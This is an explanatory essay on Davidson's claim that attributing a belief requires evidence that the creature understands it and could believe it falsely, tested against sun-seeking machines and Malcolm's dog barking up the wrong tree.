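# Davidson's demand for evidence of understanding before attributing belief

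## Belief, truth and the question of who has beliefs

A belief, as philosophers use the word, is the state of taking something to be the case. Most beliefs are ordinary, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people continue to hold such beliefs while thinking about other things. Few people dispute that adult human beings have beliefs. It is much less clear whether a baby, a dog, an octopus or a computer program has them, and the answer depends partly on facts about each of these and partly on what one takes a belief to be.

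The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) wrote in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that before anyone says a creature believes the sun is shining, there should be evidence that it understands what it is for the sun to be shining. He held that such evidence can exist only if the creature can show that it is able to believe this falsely.

Much of what people say about the minds, interests and moral standing of animals and machines assumes that they have beliefs. Saying that a chatbot lied, for instance, implies that it believed something other than what it wrote. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a fairly permissive account of belief. They add that large language models (the programs behind current chatbots, which are trained on text to continue text) may qualify under a wider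 range of theories.

### Propositional attitudes and truth conditions

Belief is one of the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a way of taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes believing that there is eggplant for dinner as holding that proposition true, and desiring it as wanting it to be true. Someone could also fear or intend that there be eggplant for dinner. Davidson uses "thought" for all of these attitudes, and for doubting and idly considering. An itch is not a propositional attitude, because it makes no sense to ask whether an itch is true. So someone can deny that a creature has beliefs without denying that it feels anything.

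The truth conditions of a belief or a sentence are what would have to be the case for it to be true. The belief that the kettle is on is true if the kettle is on. The term helps to distinguish knowing what would make something true from knowing whether it is true. Davidson's example is the proposition that it rained in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912. He neither believed nor disbelieved it, and did not even wonder about it, yet he knew what would have to have happened for it to be true. A person can also understand a proposition that nobody will ever be able to check. If the world ends instantly and without warning, no one will know that it ended at that moment, but anyone can understand the suggestion that it will.

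Truth conditions differ from truth. "Snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true, but they differ in meaning because different facts make them true. Davidson built his account of language on this distinction. He borrowed a form of statement from the logician Alfred Tarski, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". He proposed that a theory that yields a correct statement of this form for every sentence of a language would give us most of what we need to know what its speakers mean.

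Davidson held that the same understanding is present wherever there is thought. In his view, someone who has any attitude to a proposition, even complete indifference, must know its truth conditions. Much of his argument depends on this requirement, which his critics dispute in the case of dogs.

### Discriminating and having a concept

To discriminate here means to respond differently to different kinds of thing, as all animals do when they meet signs of food or danger. A hummingbird feeds on flowers in the red and infrared range. Davidson explains this by evolution, since the bird has a built-in tendency to visit flowers of those colours, and those flowers tend to keep it alive. He sees no need to suppose that the bird thinks anything about them. Learning need not involve belief either, since a creature can learn how to act, even in complicated ways, without learning *that* anything is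 so.

Davidson uses "concept" to mean an ability to judge that things are of a certain kind, and anyone who can judge can judge wrongly. A cook who reaches for the sugar and picks up the salt has classed the contents of the jar as sugar. She is wrong by her own standards, as she will discover when she tastes the custard. When Davidson's earthworm eats something poisonous, it responds to a stimulus without classing the poison as food, so it has not misclassified anything, though an onlooker may call this a mistake.

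Davidson presents his demand for evidence of understanding as partly a decision about how to use the word "concept". He acknowledges that many philosophers and psychologists credit an animal with the concept of a tree if it can tell trees from other things. He declines to follow them because he would then have to grant earthworms the concepts of dry and moist, and tomato plants the concepts of day and night. No definition would refute a reader who chose to talk about worms that way, but she would still need some way to mark the difference between a worm and a person. Davidson admits that he finds it hard to say what a creature needs, beyond the ability to tell things apart, to have a concept.

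### What an observer could find out

Davidson came to these questions through the study of language and choice. He studied at Harvard, where he met W. V. O. Quine, the strongest influence on his work. He spent part of his early career on decision theory, which includes the study of how to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her choices. He taught at Berkeley from 1981 until his death. He wrote short, dense essays rather than treatises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they form a single approach to knowledge, action, language and mind.

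That approach centres on a thought experiment Davidson called radical interpretation, in which an observer works out what a speaker means and believes with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. He adapted it from Quine, whose example is a stranger who cries "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The observer can't simply conclude that the word has to do with rabbits, because what the stranger says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and she knows neither. If he has mistaken the animal for a cat, "gavagai" might mean cat. She therefore assumes that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place, that a rabbit has just gone by, and works out a meaning on that basis. She then tests this guess against his later remarks, adjusting the meanings and beliefs she attributes to him until they fit each other and his behaviour.

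The interpreter starts from the principle of charity. She assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, and that his beliefs about what is in plain view are mostly true and concern the things that cause them. If she could find no consistency in his behaviour, she would have nothing to interpret, so charity is not a matter of goodwill, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* stresses. She can still find him wrong sometimes. Suppose she has become fairly sure that "gavagai" means rabbit, and one evening he shouts it at a brown stone. The most reasonable interpretation may be that he has made a mistake. An interpreter can therefore discover that someone believes something false, but she first needs a stock of beliefs that she takes to be true.

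Davidson drew from this the view that a believer is a being whom an observer could in principle interpret in this way. Philosophers call this position interpretationism. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead accept some form of representationalism, on which a belief involves a representation in the head that helps to produce behaviour. The difference matters in practice when a creature cannot talk, because a representationalist can still look for suitable inner states, whereas Davidson looks for behaviour that makes sense as speech as well as action. He concluded that creatures without language have no propositional attitudes, though he allowed them a mental life and did not object to people explaining what animals do in mental terms. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that most current theories of belief leave room for believers without language.

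*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* also criticizes Davidson's method. It charges that much of his philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports, and that the little justification he offers already depends on that view. If that is right, we need a separate argument to get from "no observer could find evidence of a belief here" to "there is no belief here".

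### Davidson's question and the sceptic's

The remark about the sun comes from "The Problem of Objectivity", which began as the first of ten Francqui Chair Lectures that Davidson gave at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium between October and December 1994. The Leuven journal *Tijdschrift voor Filosofie* published it in June 1995. It is also the first essay in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection whose contents Davidson settled in 2000. He died before making his final changes, and his widow, the philosopher Marcia Cavell, saw the book through to publication in 2004.

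Davidson begins the lecture by separating two questions that he thinks philosophers have confused since Descartes. When someone looks out of the window and believes that it is raining, a sceptic asks what justifies her belief, since she has only her senses to go on and they might mislead her about the rain and everything else. That question has dominated the theory of knowledge for more than three centuries. Davidson asks how she comes to be in a state that could be right or wrong about the weather at all, which he takes to be the earlier question. A false belief needs this explanation as much as a true one, because in both cases she has an idea of how things are that may differ from how they really are. Davidson calls this having the concept of objective truth, and his lectures are about where we could have got it.

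Davidson also leaves it to scientists to discover or speculate about why evolution has produced creatures that think. He finds it odd that evolution has done so, since an animal could apparently evade its enemies and look after its health without thinking. His own concern is what thought is and what makes it possible.

Descartes and Davidson ask different questions and so start from different places. Descartes tried to doubt whatever he could and to build on what was left. Davidson agrees that the existence of thought is beyond doubt, since a doubt is itself a thought, but he sees no point in pretending to doubt the rest. He assumes that there are mountains, fish and other people with minds, and that we are often justified in believing so, and he asks how creatures like us come to have such beliefs. He does not mean this to beg the question against the sceptic. Bertrand Russell had argued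 that if science is true, our claims to knowledge of the world are groundless, because according to science everything we know of the world reaches us through the senses. Davidson rejects a step in this argument, but he takes its existence to prove that someone can start from common sense and still end up a sceptic.

Davidson did hope that his question would help with the older one. If nobody can doubt anything without already knowing that there are other minds and a shared world, then the sceptic's doubt has no coherent content. Davidson had called this a refutation of scepticism in earlier work. Richard Rorty scolded him for it and said that his real message to the sceptic was to "get lost". In the lecture, Davidson is inclined to agree that he is dismissing the sceptic rather than answering him. Near the end, he also concedes that he has not yet shown why it is absurd to doubt the external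 world or explained what makes the concept of objective truth available to us.

In this first lecture, Davidson sets out a series of conditions that anything must meet to count as thinking. He mentions the sun on page 12 of the book, where he considers whether a creature could have one thought and no others.

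## A creature that acts as if the sun were shining

Davidson asks what it would be like for a creature to have only one thought, the belief that the sun is now shining here. Such a creature might stay in sunny places and avoid the shade, take off some of its clothes, hang things out to dry and put on sunglasses. Anyone watching would find it natural to say that it believes the sun is out. But Davidson points out that an engineer could easily design a machine that did all this, and we wouldn't credit the machine with a single thought. He adds that most of us don't seriously suppose that a thermostat thinks the room is at a certain temperature, or that a falling stone believes the earth's centre of gravity lies in the direction it is travelling.

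Davidson makes a similar point about plants in *Externalisms*, where he describes a field of sunflowers that turn together to face the sun. He denies that they are following a rule, because they have no concepts to misapply. If one of them turned towards a floodlight, it would no more have mistaken the floodlight for the sun than the earthworm mistakes poison for food.

For Davidson, acting as if the sun were shining is not enough to show that a creature believes it is. He explains what else he requires, and draws his conclusion about single thoughts, in less than a page.

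### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A creature or machine could do everything on Davidson's list (seek the sun, dry its washing, put on sunglasses) without having any thoughts.
2. So before we say that a creature believes the sun is shining, we should ask for evidence that it understands what it is for the sun to be shining.
3. Such evidence is possible only if the creature can show that it is capable of holding this belief when it is false.
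4. To demonstrate this, the creature must show an independent understanding of the concepts of the sun, of shining and of now, and of how they combine.
5. No creature could understand all that without having many beliefs besides the belief that the sun is shining.
6. If a creature could not possibly give such evidence, it does not have the belief.
7. Therefore no creature can have a single, isolated thought.

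Davidson doesn't number his steps, and he commits to step 6 only indirectly, in answer to an objection. A reader could dispute any step before the conclusion.

Someone could reject step 1 by saying that the machine does have a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a creature has beliefs if everyday psychology predicts and explains its behaviour well, even if nothing in its head corresponds to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports the usual objection that this would give beliefs to thermostats and laptops. Davidson has no argument here against a reader who accepts that result, since he appeals only to what most of us are inclined to say. His example is also easier to accept because his list of behaviours is short. It is easy to build a machine that puts on sunglasses in bright light, but much harder to build one that also brings in the washing when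 a neighbour mentions rain. Davidson could reply that this extra behaviour is the kind of evidence he is asking for.

Step 2 goes from the claim that sun-seeking behaviour proves little to the claim that belief requires understanding. A critic could accept the first claim but say that a creature believes the sun is shining if it has an inner state that normally occurs in sunshine and guides what it does, whether or not it understands anything. Davidson gives his reason for requiring understanding a few pages earlier. He argues that if a creature did not know what it would be for a proposition to be true, there would be no answer to the question of which proposition it was entertaining. A creature that lies on a hot rock may be responding to the sun, to warmth or to bright light. Davidson thinks that only the creature's own grasp of what would make its thought true can settle that the thought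 is about the sun.

Step 3 asks for a *false* belief because, while the sun is shining, a creature that believes it is shining and a device that reacts to light may do exactly the same things. An observer can hope to tell them apart only when what the creature believes differs from the facts. But this can't work as a simple test, because an observer who has established that the creature has a false belief has already established that it has a belief. The requirement also doesn't fit every belief. Nobody can believe falsely that she exists, or that two and two make four, yet people believe both. Davidson states the requirement only for the sun, and in cases like these he would have to rely on the demand for understanding.

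In step 4, Davidson moves from a suggestion to a requirement. He first writes that the creature *might* demonstrate its ability to believe falsely by showing an independent understanding of the concepts involved. Two sentences later, he says he does not think "anything less" should count as showing that a creature has a thought. By "independent" he seems to mean that the creature can use each concept apart from this one belief. For example, if it understands shining, it can also think of a lamp as shining; if it understands what the sun is, it can think of the sun as hidden behind a cloud or below the horizon; and if it understands "now", it can contrast the present with this morning. Other philosophers have made a similar demand, which they call the generality constraint and take from Gareth Evans. In the encyclopedia's example, a dog that can think that it is chasing a cat should also be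 able to think that a cat is chasing it.

Many animals would probably fail a test like that, but they may not need to pass it. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for what it does that are tied to one context, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". She agrees with Davidson that such reasons must be connected to others and that the animal must be able to make mistakes, but she denies that it must be able to carry its inferences over into any other context. A lizard might, for example, weigh sunshine against the risk of hawks when it chooses where to bask, yet be unable to use what it knows about the sun for anything else. If Hurley is right, the lizard could have its own reason for moving into the sun without the free-standing concepts of step 4.

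Davidson's case for step 5 is stronger. A creature might have an inner state that comes on in sunshine, and no other state that has anything to do with the sun, shining or the present time. The state would then be like the oil warning light on a dashboard, which comes on when the oil is low but has no part that stands for oil or for being low. We describe the state with a sentence of several words, but only the sentence has that structure. To find a concept of shining in the creature, we would have to find the same concept in another of its thoughts, so the creature would need to have more than one thought.

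Davidson adds on the next page that someone who can judge that this water is drinkable, and who has the concept of negation, can also judge that it is not drinkable, that it is not the case that it is not drinkable, and so on without end. He therefore sees little sense in counting thoughts.

A critic can still ask whether these further thoughts have to be *beliefs*. The oil-light comparison suggests that the creature must be able to judge that a lamp is shining, but it does not obviously follow that the creature has ever made that judgment or has any other beliefs about lamps or the sun. Davidson thinks it must have many, because he doubts that anyone could have the concept of the sun and believe nothing about it. He says, though, that no definite number of beliefs is required and that the cases form a continuum.

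### Three readings of "believe falsely"

There are three readings of what a creature must be able to do to have a false belief. On a weak reading, it only needs to be able to enter a state that represents something as true when it isn't. On a middle reading, it must also be able to use other evidence to detect and correct such a state. On a strong reading, it must also grasp that what it believes may be false.

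A robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference. It stores a map of the living room, and when the owner moves the sofa, the map is wrong, which is enough for the weak reading. If the robot bumps into the sofa and redraws the map, it has at least the beginnings of what the middle reading requires. But nothing in this suggests that the robot has any idea that its map could be wrong. Davidson makes almost the same comparison when he writes that a creature might build up a "map" of its surroundings with no idea that the map stood for anything, or could therefore be wrong.

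Davidson holds the strong reading. On page 7 of the book he writes that "one cannot have a belief without understanding that beliefs may be false". On page 9 he claims that no creature can have a concept, entertain propositions, form judgements or have the concept of truth without doing all four. On page 10 he goes further, saying that nobody can be right or wrong without knowing that it is possible to be right or wrong. That claim sounds too strong, since a child who says that a whale is a fish is wrong even if it has never occurred to her that she could be. Davidson would answer that if she had no idea of being right or wrong, she would not be saying anything about whales.

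Yet the argument on page 12 doesn't seem to require all this. There Davidson lists the concepts of the sun, of shining and of now, but not the concept of belief or of error. The conclusion that no creature has just one thought already follows on the middle reading. A creature that corrects its view that the sun is shining must do so in light of something else, such as the darkness of the rest of the sky, so it has at least two states that bear on each other. The conclusion doesn't follow on the weak reading, because a lone state that comes on in sunshine could also come on at the wrong time, and it would then be false without depending on any other state.

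Davidson would probably deny that the argument can stop at the middle reading. The creature on page 12 has to show that it can *believe* falsely, and he has already said that nobody believes anything without understanding that beliefs may be false. The strong reading therefore comes from what he means by "believe". A reader who doubts that meaning can accept what he says about single thoughts and still think that animals have many beliefs.

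Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle take roughly this position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree that beliefs are by nature open to revision in light of sensory evidence for or against them, but deny that a creature has to be aware of revising its beliefs, or have the concept of belief, to revise them.

### A lamp at night

An imaginary machine sits in a garden shed. It comes out when a sensor on the roof reads more than 20,000 lux (a measure of how much light falls on a surface) and goes back in when the reading drops. Its designer chose that figure so that the machine would come out in bright sunshine but not on a dull day. An experimenter wants to know whether the machine, when it comes out, believes that the sun is shining, so she tries to catch it making a mistake.

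| What she does and sees | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shines a bright lamp on the sensor at midnight, and the machine comes out. | A false belief, provided that the machine's state represents sunshine and not just bright light | No evidence, because the machine has corrected nothing | No evidence |
| Thick cloud covers the sky at noon, and the machine stays in. | No evidence of a false belief, since the sun is not shining on the garden | No evidence | No evidence |
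| She repeats the lamp test after connecting a clock that reads midnight, and the machine stays out. | The same as with the lamp alone | Evidence against belief, because the machine had contrary evidence and did not use it | Evidence against belief |
| She repeats the lamp test with the clock, and the machine comes out and then goes back in. | The same as with the lamp alone | Some evidence of belief, if going back in is a correction | Not enough |

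Whether the machine makes an error in the lamp test depends on what its state represents. If the state means that the sun is shining, it is false at midnight, but if it means that there are more than 20,000 lux on the roof, it is true and the machine has made no mistake. The cloud test doesn't help to decide between these interpretations, because on an overcast day the sun is not shining on the garden and the reading is also low.

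Davidson raises this problem in general form on page 8. He says that the causes of a sensory response run from the nerves back through the skin to the world, and that we need to know which point along this chain a belief is about. In the machine's case, the candidates include the sun, the light on the roof and the current in the sensor. A defender of the weak reading could appeal to the designer, who meant the sensor to detect sunshine. Davidson would reply that the mistake then exists only from the designer's point of view.

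The cloud test is more useful for finding out whether the machine has an independent grasp of "sun" and "shining". A gardener who stays in because it is cloudy at noon knows that the sun is still in the sky, so she may leave her hat by the door and look out from time to time. At midnight she goes to bed. If the machine does the same thing under cloud at noon as it does at midnight, it gives no sign of distinguishing a sun that isn't shining here from a sun that isn't in the sky. If it waited by the door at noon and shut down at midnight, the experimenter would have a little evidence that it distinguishes the two.

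The machine may not have noticed its error even if it goes back in after the clock has contradicted the sensor. The designer could get the same result by adding a rule that sends the machine in whenever the clock reads between sunset and sunrise. That rule would narrow the trigger without giving the machine any way to find out that it was wrong. To tell the difference, the experimenter could set the clock wrong as well, or offer evidence for which nobody wrote a rule, such as frost on the grass. She could also see whether, after a few nights of this, the machine came to rely less on a sensor that lamps can fool. The more the machine responded of its own accord to different kinds of evidence, the stronger the case that it had corrected itself.

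Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds, thinks that evidence of this kind would justify talk of concepts. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he proposes that researchers look for signs that an animal monitors its own errors in telling things apart, which they can do without relying on language. He argues that only an internal representation that we can reasonably call a concept could explain an ability to detect one's own errors.

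Davidson would not be satisfied. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, quotes a passage in which Davidson says that correcting behaviour does not in itself teach that the behaviour is incorrect. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so it won't overflow, because nothing comes to master a concept in either case. The passage is mainly about correction from outside, by a parent or by nature, so it doesn't quite answer Allen, who is interested in animals that catch their own mistakes. But Davidson also has a doubt about self-correction. He likens the senses to messengers who bring us all our news of the world, and asks how it can help to question another messenger if we don't trust the first. A machine that checks its light sensor against a clock is in this position, since it only compares one signal with another.

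Davidson acknowledges that people, too, cannot step outside their own minds to compare their beliefs with the things they are about. He therefore has to explain what lets people think of a belief as false, and he looks for the explanation in their communication with one another. Without such an explanation, the strong reading would rule out human beliefs as well as the machine's.

The example also shows a danger in how Davidson begins the argument. He dismisses sun-seeking as evidence because a designer could build a machine that does it. But a designer could also build a machine that does almost any single thing the experimenter might ask for, including habitually double-checking before it comes out. If this were always a good reason to set evidence aside, no behaviour could count, and we would have no evidence of one another's beliefs either. So Davidson can't rely on the fact that someone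 could program the behaviour. He has to say that thought shows itself in a large pattern of behaviour that makes sense only if the creature has many connected beliefs, which is close to what he says in step 5.

### From no possible evidence to no belief

Steps 2 to 5 are about what we should ask for before we attribute a belief, while the conclusion is about which beliefs can exist. Davidson needs step 6 to get from one to the other. In most subjects a step like that would be a mistake. For example, Julius Caesar had some number of hairs on his head when he died, even though no one will ever find out how many.

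Davidson's requirement can be met even when no one has the evidence. He says that there has to be such evidence "whether or not we as observers have it". A patient who is awake but paralysed by an anaesthetic may believe that the sun is shining on her bed. She can't demonstrate anything at that moment, and the surgeon may not know that she is conscious, but she would have plenty to say about the sunshine if the drug wore off. Davidson speaks of a creature's "actual or potential" behaviour, which seems to cover her. He excludes only a creature that would do nothing, in any circumstances, that showed it understood what it supposedly believed.

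Even so, the step resembles verificationism, here the view that a creature thinks nothing if nobody could establish what it thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle and Colin McGinn have read Davidson this way. They were discussing a related argument, in which he points out how hard it is to say exactly what a dog thinks about a cat. They objected that a creature may still have thoughts even if nobody can prove what they are. Davidson has denied that he relies on any such principle in that argument. On page 12, however, he does move from what could count as evidence for a thought to whether there can be such a thought.

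Davidson anticipates the objection that a creature could have a thought even if nothing in its actual or potential behaviour distinguished it from a creature without thought that nature had programmed to react appropriately. He replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that a creature can have a thought even if it could not possibly show that it grasps what the thought is.

The reply is fair but incomplete. Anyone who offers the hidden thinker as a *refutation* of Davidson assumes that such a thinker is possible, which is the point in dispute. But Davidson needs to show that such a thinker is impossible, and pointing out his opponent's assumption doesn't show this. As of page 12, each side relies on an assumption that the other rejects.

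*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that Davidson must assume that for every being with thoughts, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs if she had access to all its potential behaviour. The fact that we often understand one another doesn't establish this. Some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair must feel good to sit in. The essay offers as a possible counterexample a man whose overriding aim is to deceive anyone who tries to find out what he thinks, and who would rather die than give himself away. His thoughts cause his behaviour, as other people's do, but perhaps no interpreter could work out his thoughts from it.

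Davidson could say that the deceiver would talk freely if he no longer wanted to deceive people, and that this is part of his potential behaviour. But if we may change what a creature wants before asking how it would behave, it is less clear what the requirement rules out, because we might equally ask what a creature whose only belief is that the sun is shining would do if it had a few more beliefs.

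In a more extreme case from 1965, recounted in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but who never wince or scream and mention it only in pleasant, well-modulated voices. He then imagined a world in which nobody reports pain at all. This gives Davidson's critics some support, because if a pain could be that well hidden, perhaps a belief could be too. But someone could be in pain without understanding anything. A belief, unlike a pain, is true or false. It has to be the belief *that* something is so, and Davidson can ask what gives the hidden belief its content.

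This gives Davidson a better defence than the charge of question-begging. On page 9 he argues that unless a creature knows what would make a proposition true, nothing determines which proposition it is entertaining. If he is right, a creature that could never show any grasp of what it is for the sun to be shining has no belief about the sun, because nothing in the creature would make the belief about the sun rather than about warmth or light. The argument no longer depends on what observers can find out. But it works only if nothing except a grasp of truth conditions can give a belief its content. Those who think an inner state can be about the sun because of what normally causes it, or because of what it is for, will disagree. The dispute is then about step 2 and has little to do with evidence.

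Couto reads Davidson as making a more modest claim. She argues that he never meant to deny that creatures without language think, and that his arguments show only that we could never confirm that they do. She points to an earlier essay in which he says he has given a proposal, which we need not accept, rather than an argument. On her reading, it may be useful to explain a dog's behaviour by saying it believes its owner is home, or to say something similar of a heat-seeking missile, but this doesn't show that either literally believes anything. Davidson would then not need the troublesome sixth step, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the sun passage, where he concludes that it is "not possible" for a creature to have a single, isolated thought.

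Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, traces the difficulty to Davidson's view of interpretation. If a creature has beliefs when we ought to interpret it as having them, then asking what justifies us in attributing a belief is nearly the same as asking what it is to have one. She thinks this is hard to reconcile with Davidson's apparent conviction that beliefs are real states with physical causes and effects. Someone who thinks beliefs are real in this sense should expect some signs of belief to be neither necessary nor conclusive.

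Roskies compares reasonable and predictable behaviour to a medical symptom. A rash may be good evidence that a patient has Lyme disease, although many people with rashes don't have the disease and some people with the disease never get a rash. A doctor still considers the rash, even though it doesn't define the disease. Roskies suggests that behaviour is evidence of belief in the same way, though it can mislead us. She has in mind Davidson's insistence on language, but the point applies just as well to page 12. A creature that seeks the sun and dries its washing may turn out to be a machine of the kind Davidson describes, but we might still be right to think it more likely to have beliefs than a creature that does neither.

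Doctors can find out how often the rash accompanies Lyme disease, because they know the disease is a bacterial infection and can test for it in other ways. There is no agreed independent test for belief in animals or machines, so we cannot check in the same way how reliably sun-seeking indicates a belief that the sun is out. In humans, sun-seeking usually goes with that belief, and we know this because we can ask them. How far that supports the same conclusion about a lizard depends on how similar the lizard is to us in the relevant ways, and people who disagree about what belief is will disagree about which ways are relevant.

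## A dog barking up the wrong tree

A dog chases the neighbour's cat across a garden. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak, paws at its trunk and barks into the branches. Someone watching from a window says, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak."

Norman Malcolm told this story in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* credits him with a large part in defending Wittgenstein's philosophy in America. Malcolm thought the person at the window was almost certainly right. But in his terms, a dog can think that the cat went up the oak and still can't *have the thought* that it did, because that would mean being aware of its own awareness, which takes language.

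The story is a harder case for Davidson than a machine that seeks the sun. Most people already believe that dogs have beliefs, and this dog seems to have a false one, since it is looking for the cat in a tree where the cat isn't. That is enough on the weak reading of "believe falsely". The dog doesn't correct itself, so the story doesn't satisfy the middle reading, but we can easily add an ending in which the cat mews and the dog leaves the oak for the maple.

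In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson first points out how much the person at the window has assumed. To explain the barking by a belief, she must also suppose that the dog wants to catch the cat, that it ran to the oak because of this desire and its belief about where the cat went, and that it is now frustrated. Davidson accepts that if we are entitled to attribute the belief, we are entitled to attribute the desire and the intention too. His doubts are about what exactly the dog is supposed to believe.

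### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose that no other tree in view is as old as the oak, and that the cat also escaped up it during an earlier chase. Davidson asks whether the dog, in that case, takes the cat to be in the oldest tree around, or in the one it climbed before. He finds it hard to make sense of these questions.

When we report a person's belief, it can matter how we describe the thing the belief is about. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals and was the first postmaster general of the United States. Sam may believe that Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general did, because he may not know that they were the same man. So a true report of Sam's belief can become false when we replace "Franklin" with "the first postmaster general". Philosophers call such reports intensional, or semantically opaque. Davidson takes opacity to be a mark of talk about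 propositional attitudes, such as belief. If it makes no difference how we describe the oak when we report the dog's belief, he suspects that we aren't attributing a propositional attitude to the dog.

An experimenter could answer some of these questions about the dog. She could test whether it responds differently to old and young trees, and if it doesn't, she would have no reason to mention the oak's age in describing what it thinks. To test whether it remembers the oak as the place where the cat went last time, she could let the cat vanish behind a hedge and see whether the dog runs straight to the oak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a strategy of this kind to David Armstrong, Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez. They propose studying what an animal can tell apart, and then stipulating the meanings of the words in our reports so that the reports credit it with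 no more than it needs.

Davidson answers that without speech the evidence can never "justify the fine distinctions we are used to making in attribution of thought". He is probably right that no experiment would leave us with exactly one description of the dog's thought. The dog may think of the cat as a cat, as a small furry thing or as the thing it was chasing, and its behaviour might be the same in each case.

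But we may not need to settle on one description of what the dog has in mind to know that it has made a mistake. There is no cat, small furry thing or fugitive up the oak, so the dog is wrong whichever of these it has in mind. A more troubling possibility is that its state isn't about where the cat is. The oak may still smell of cat from yesterday, and the dog may be barking at the smell. Its state would then be accurate, just as the machine in the shed would be accurate if its state meant only that the roof was brightly lit. The experimenter could test this by putting the cat's scent on a third tree. If the dog still went to the oak, the smell would be a poor explanation.

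### Black snakes, men and planets

Davidson also asks whether the dog can think of anything *as a tree*. He doesn't see how it could unless it had many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Without a good number of these, he says, we have no reason to say its belief is about a tree, let alone an oak. It also couldn't think of the cat as a cat without many beliefs about cats.

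Davidson's holism about belief is the thesis that a belief has its content only through its relations to many other beliefs. On page 10 of *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson illustrates it with someone who merely wonders whether she is seeing a black snake. She must believe that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, that it moves sinuously and that it is smaller than a mountain. She must also believe that a black thing isn't green, and that she can see something without touching it. If most of what she believed about "snakes" were false, her belief that she was seeing one would not be about snakes.

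Davidson makes a similar point about the concept of a man on pages 136 and 137. A horse can tell men from other animals. But we would deny that somebody had the concept of a man, he says, if she had no idea that a father is a man, that each man has a mother and a father of his own, or that normal adults think. He adds that he could easily learn to pick out planets in the night sky, as lights that are smaller than the moon and don't twinkle, without having a clear idea of what a planet is.

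Davidson admits that the list of things a person must believe in order to wonder about a black snake is very long, perhaps infinite, and that it isn't definite what belongs on it. The list is indefinite because he agrees with Quine that there is no sharp line between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. If there were such a line, the required beliefs could be the ones that spell out the meaning of "snake". Without it, Davidson can say only that some beliefs matter more than others. For example, his belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing to what he means by rain, but his belief that rain comes from water condensing in the air contributes a great deal.

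Davidson's admission that no particular belief is compulsory makes his examples harder to use against the dog. A two-year-old who points at the postman and says "man" may never have considered whether every man has a mother. If we excuse her, we can't deny that the dog has beliefs about trees simply because it doesn't know that trees need water. We have to look at how much it does know. A dog may well believe that trees stay where they are, that cats can climb them and that a cat up a tree is out of reach. Davidson himself says the dog would need to believe, among other things, that cats can climb trees and that the cat it saw a moment ago is still nearby.

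Davidson would reply that each of these beliefs needs others to support it. Wherever we start, he says, we soon come to beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a dog, and without them the first belief looks doubtful too. This fairly describes what happens when we try to spell out a dog's opinions. But if the dog needs no particular belief in order to have the others, our failure to find one doesn't show that the rest are missing.

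### A belief about that tree, whatever the dog calls it

Armstrong thought we could report the dog's belief without knowing how the dog thinks of the tree. Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) sets out the proposal at length before attacking it. An opaque report of a belief gives its content as the believer thinks of it, while a transparent report only identifies the things the belief is about, in whatever words suit the speaker. For example, we might say that Oedipus believed of his own mother that she would make him a good wife, though he would never have put it that way.

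Armstrong claimed that our reports about animals are transparent. When we say that the dog believes its master is at the door, we mean it has some concept that picks out the man we call its master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". We don't know what these concepts are, and Armstrong thought animal psychologists might need generations to find out.

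Stich objects that no ordinary English report works like this. A transparent report lets us swap one name for another name of the same thing. Armstrong also needs to swap one *predicate* for another that is true of the same things, because the dog's concept of being up a tree may differ from ours as much as its concept of the tree does. In Stich's example, Jones believes the department chairman is going to audit his class, and the people who are going to audit it happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. Nobody would conclude that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born in captivity. Stich concedes that the problem is superficial, because Armstrong could invent a new verb, "believes*", and define it to allow both kinds of swap.

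Davidson had considered a proposal very like Armstrong's. He replied that even if we say only that the dog thinks, *of that oak*, that the cat went up it, we imply that the dog has some way of thinking of the oak. Armstrong agreed. He said that opaque reports were more fundamental, and that transparent reports were useful when we don't know the exact content of a belief. So Davidson's reply doesn't refute Armstrong unless Davidson can also show that there is no such content for psychologists to find.

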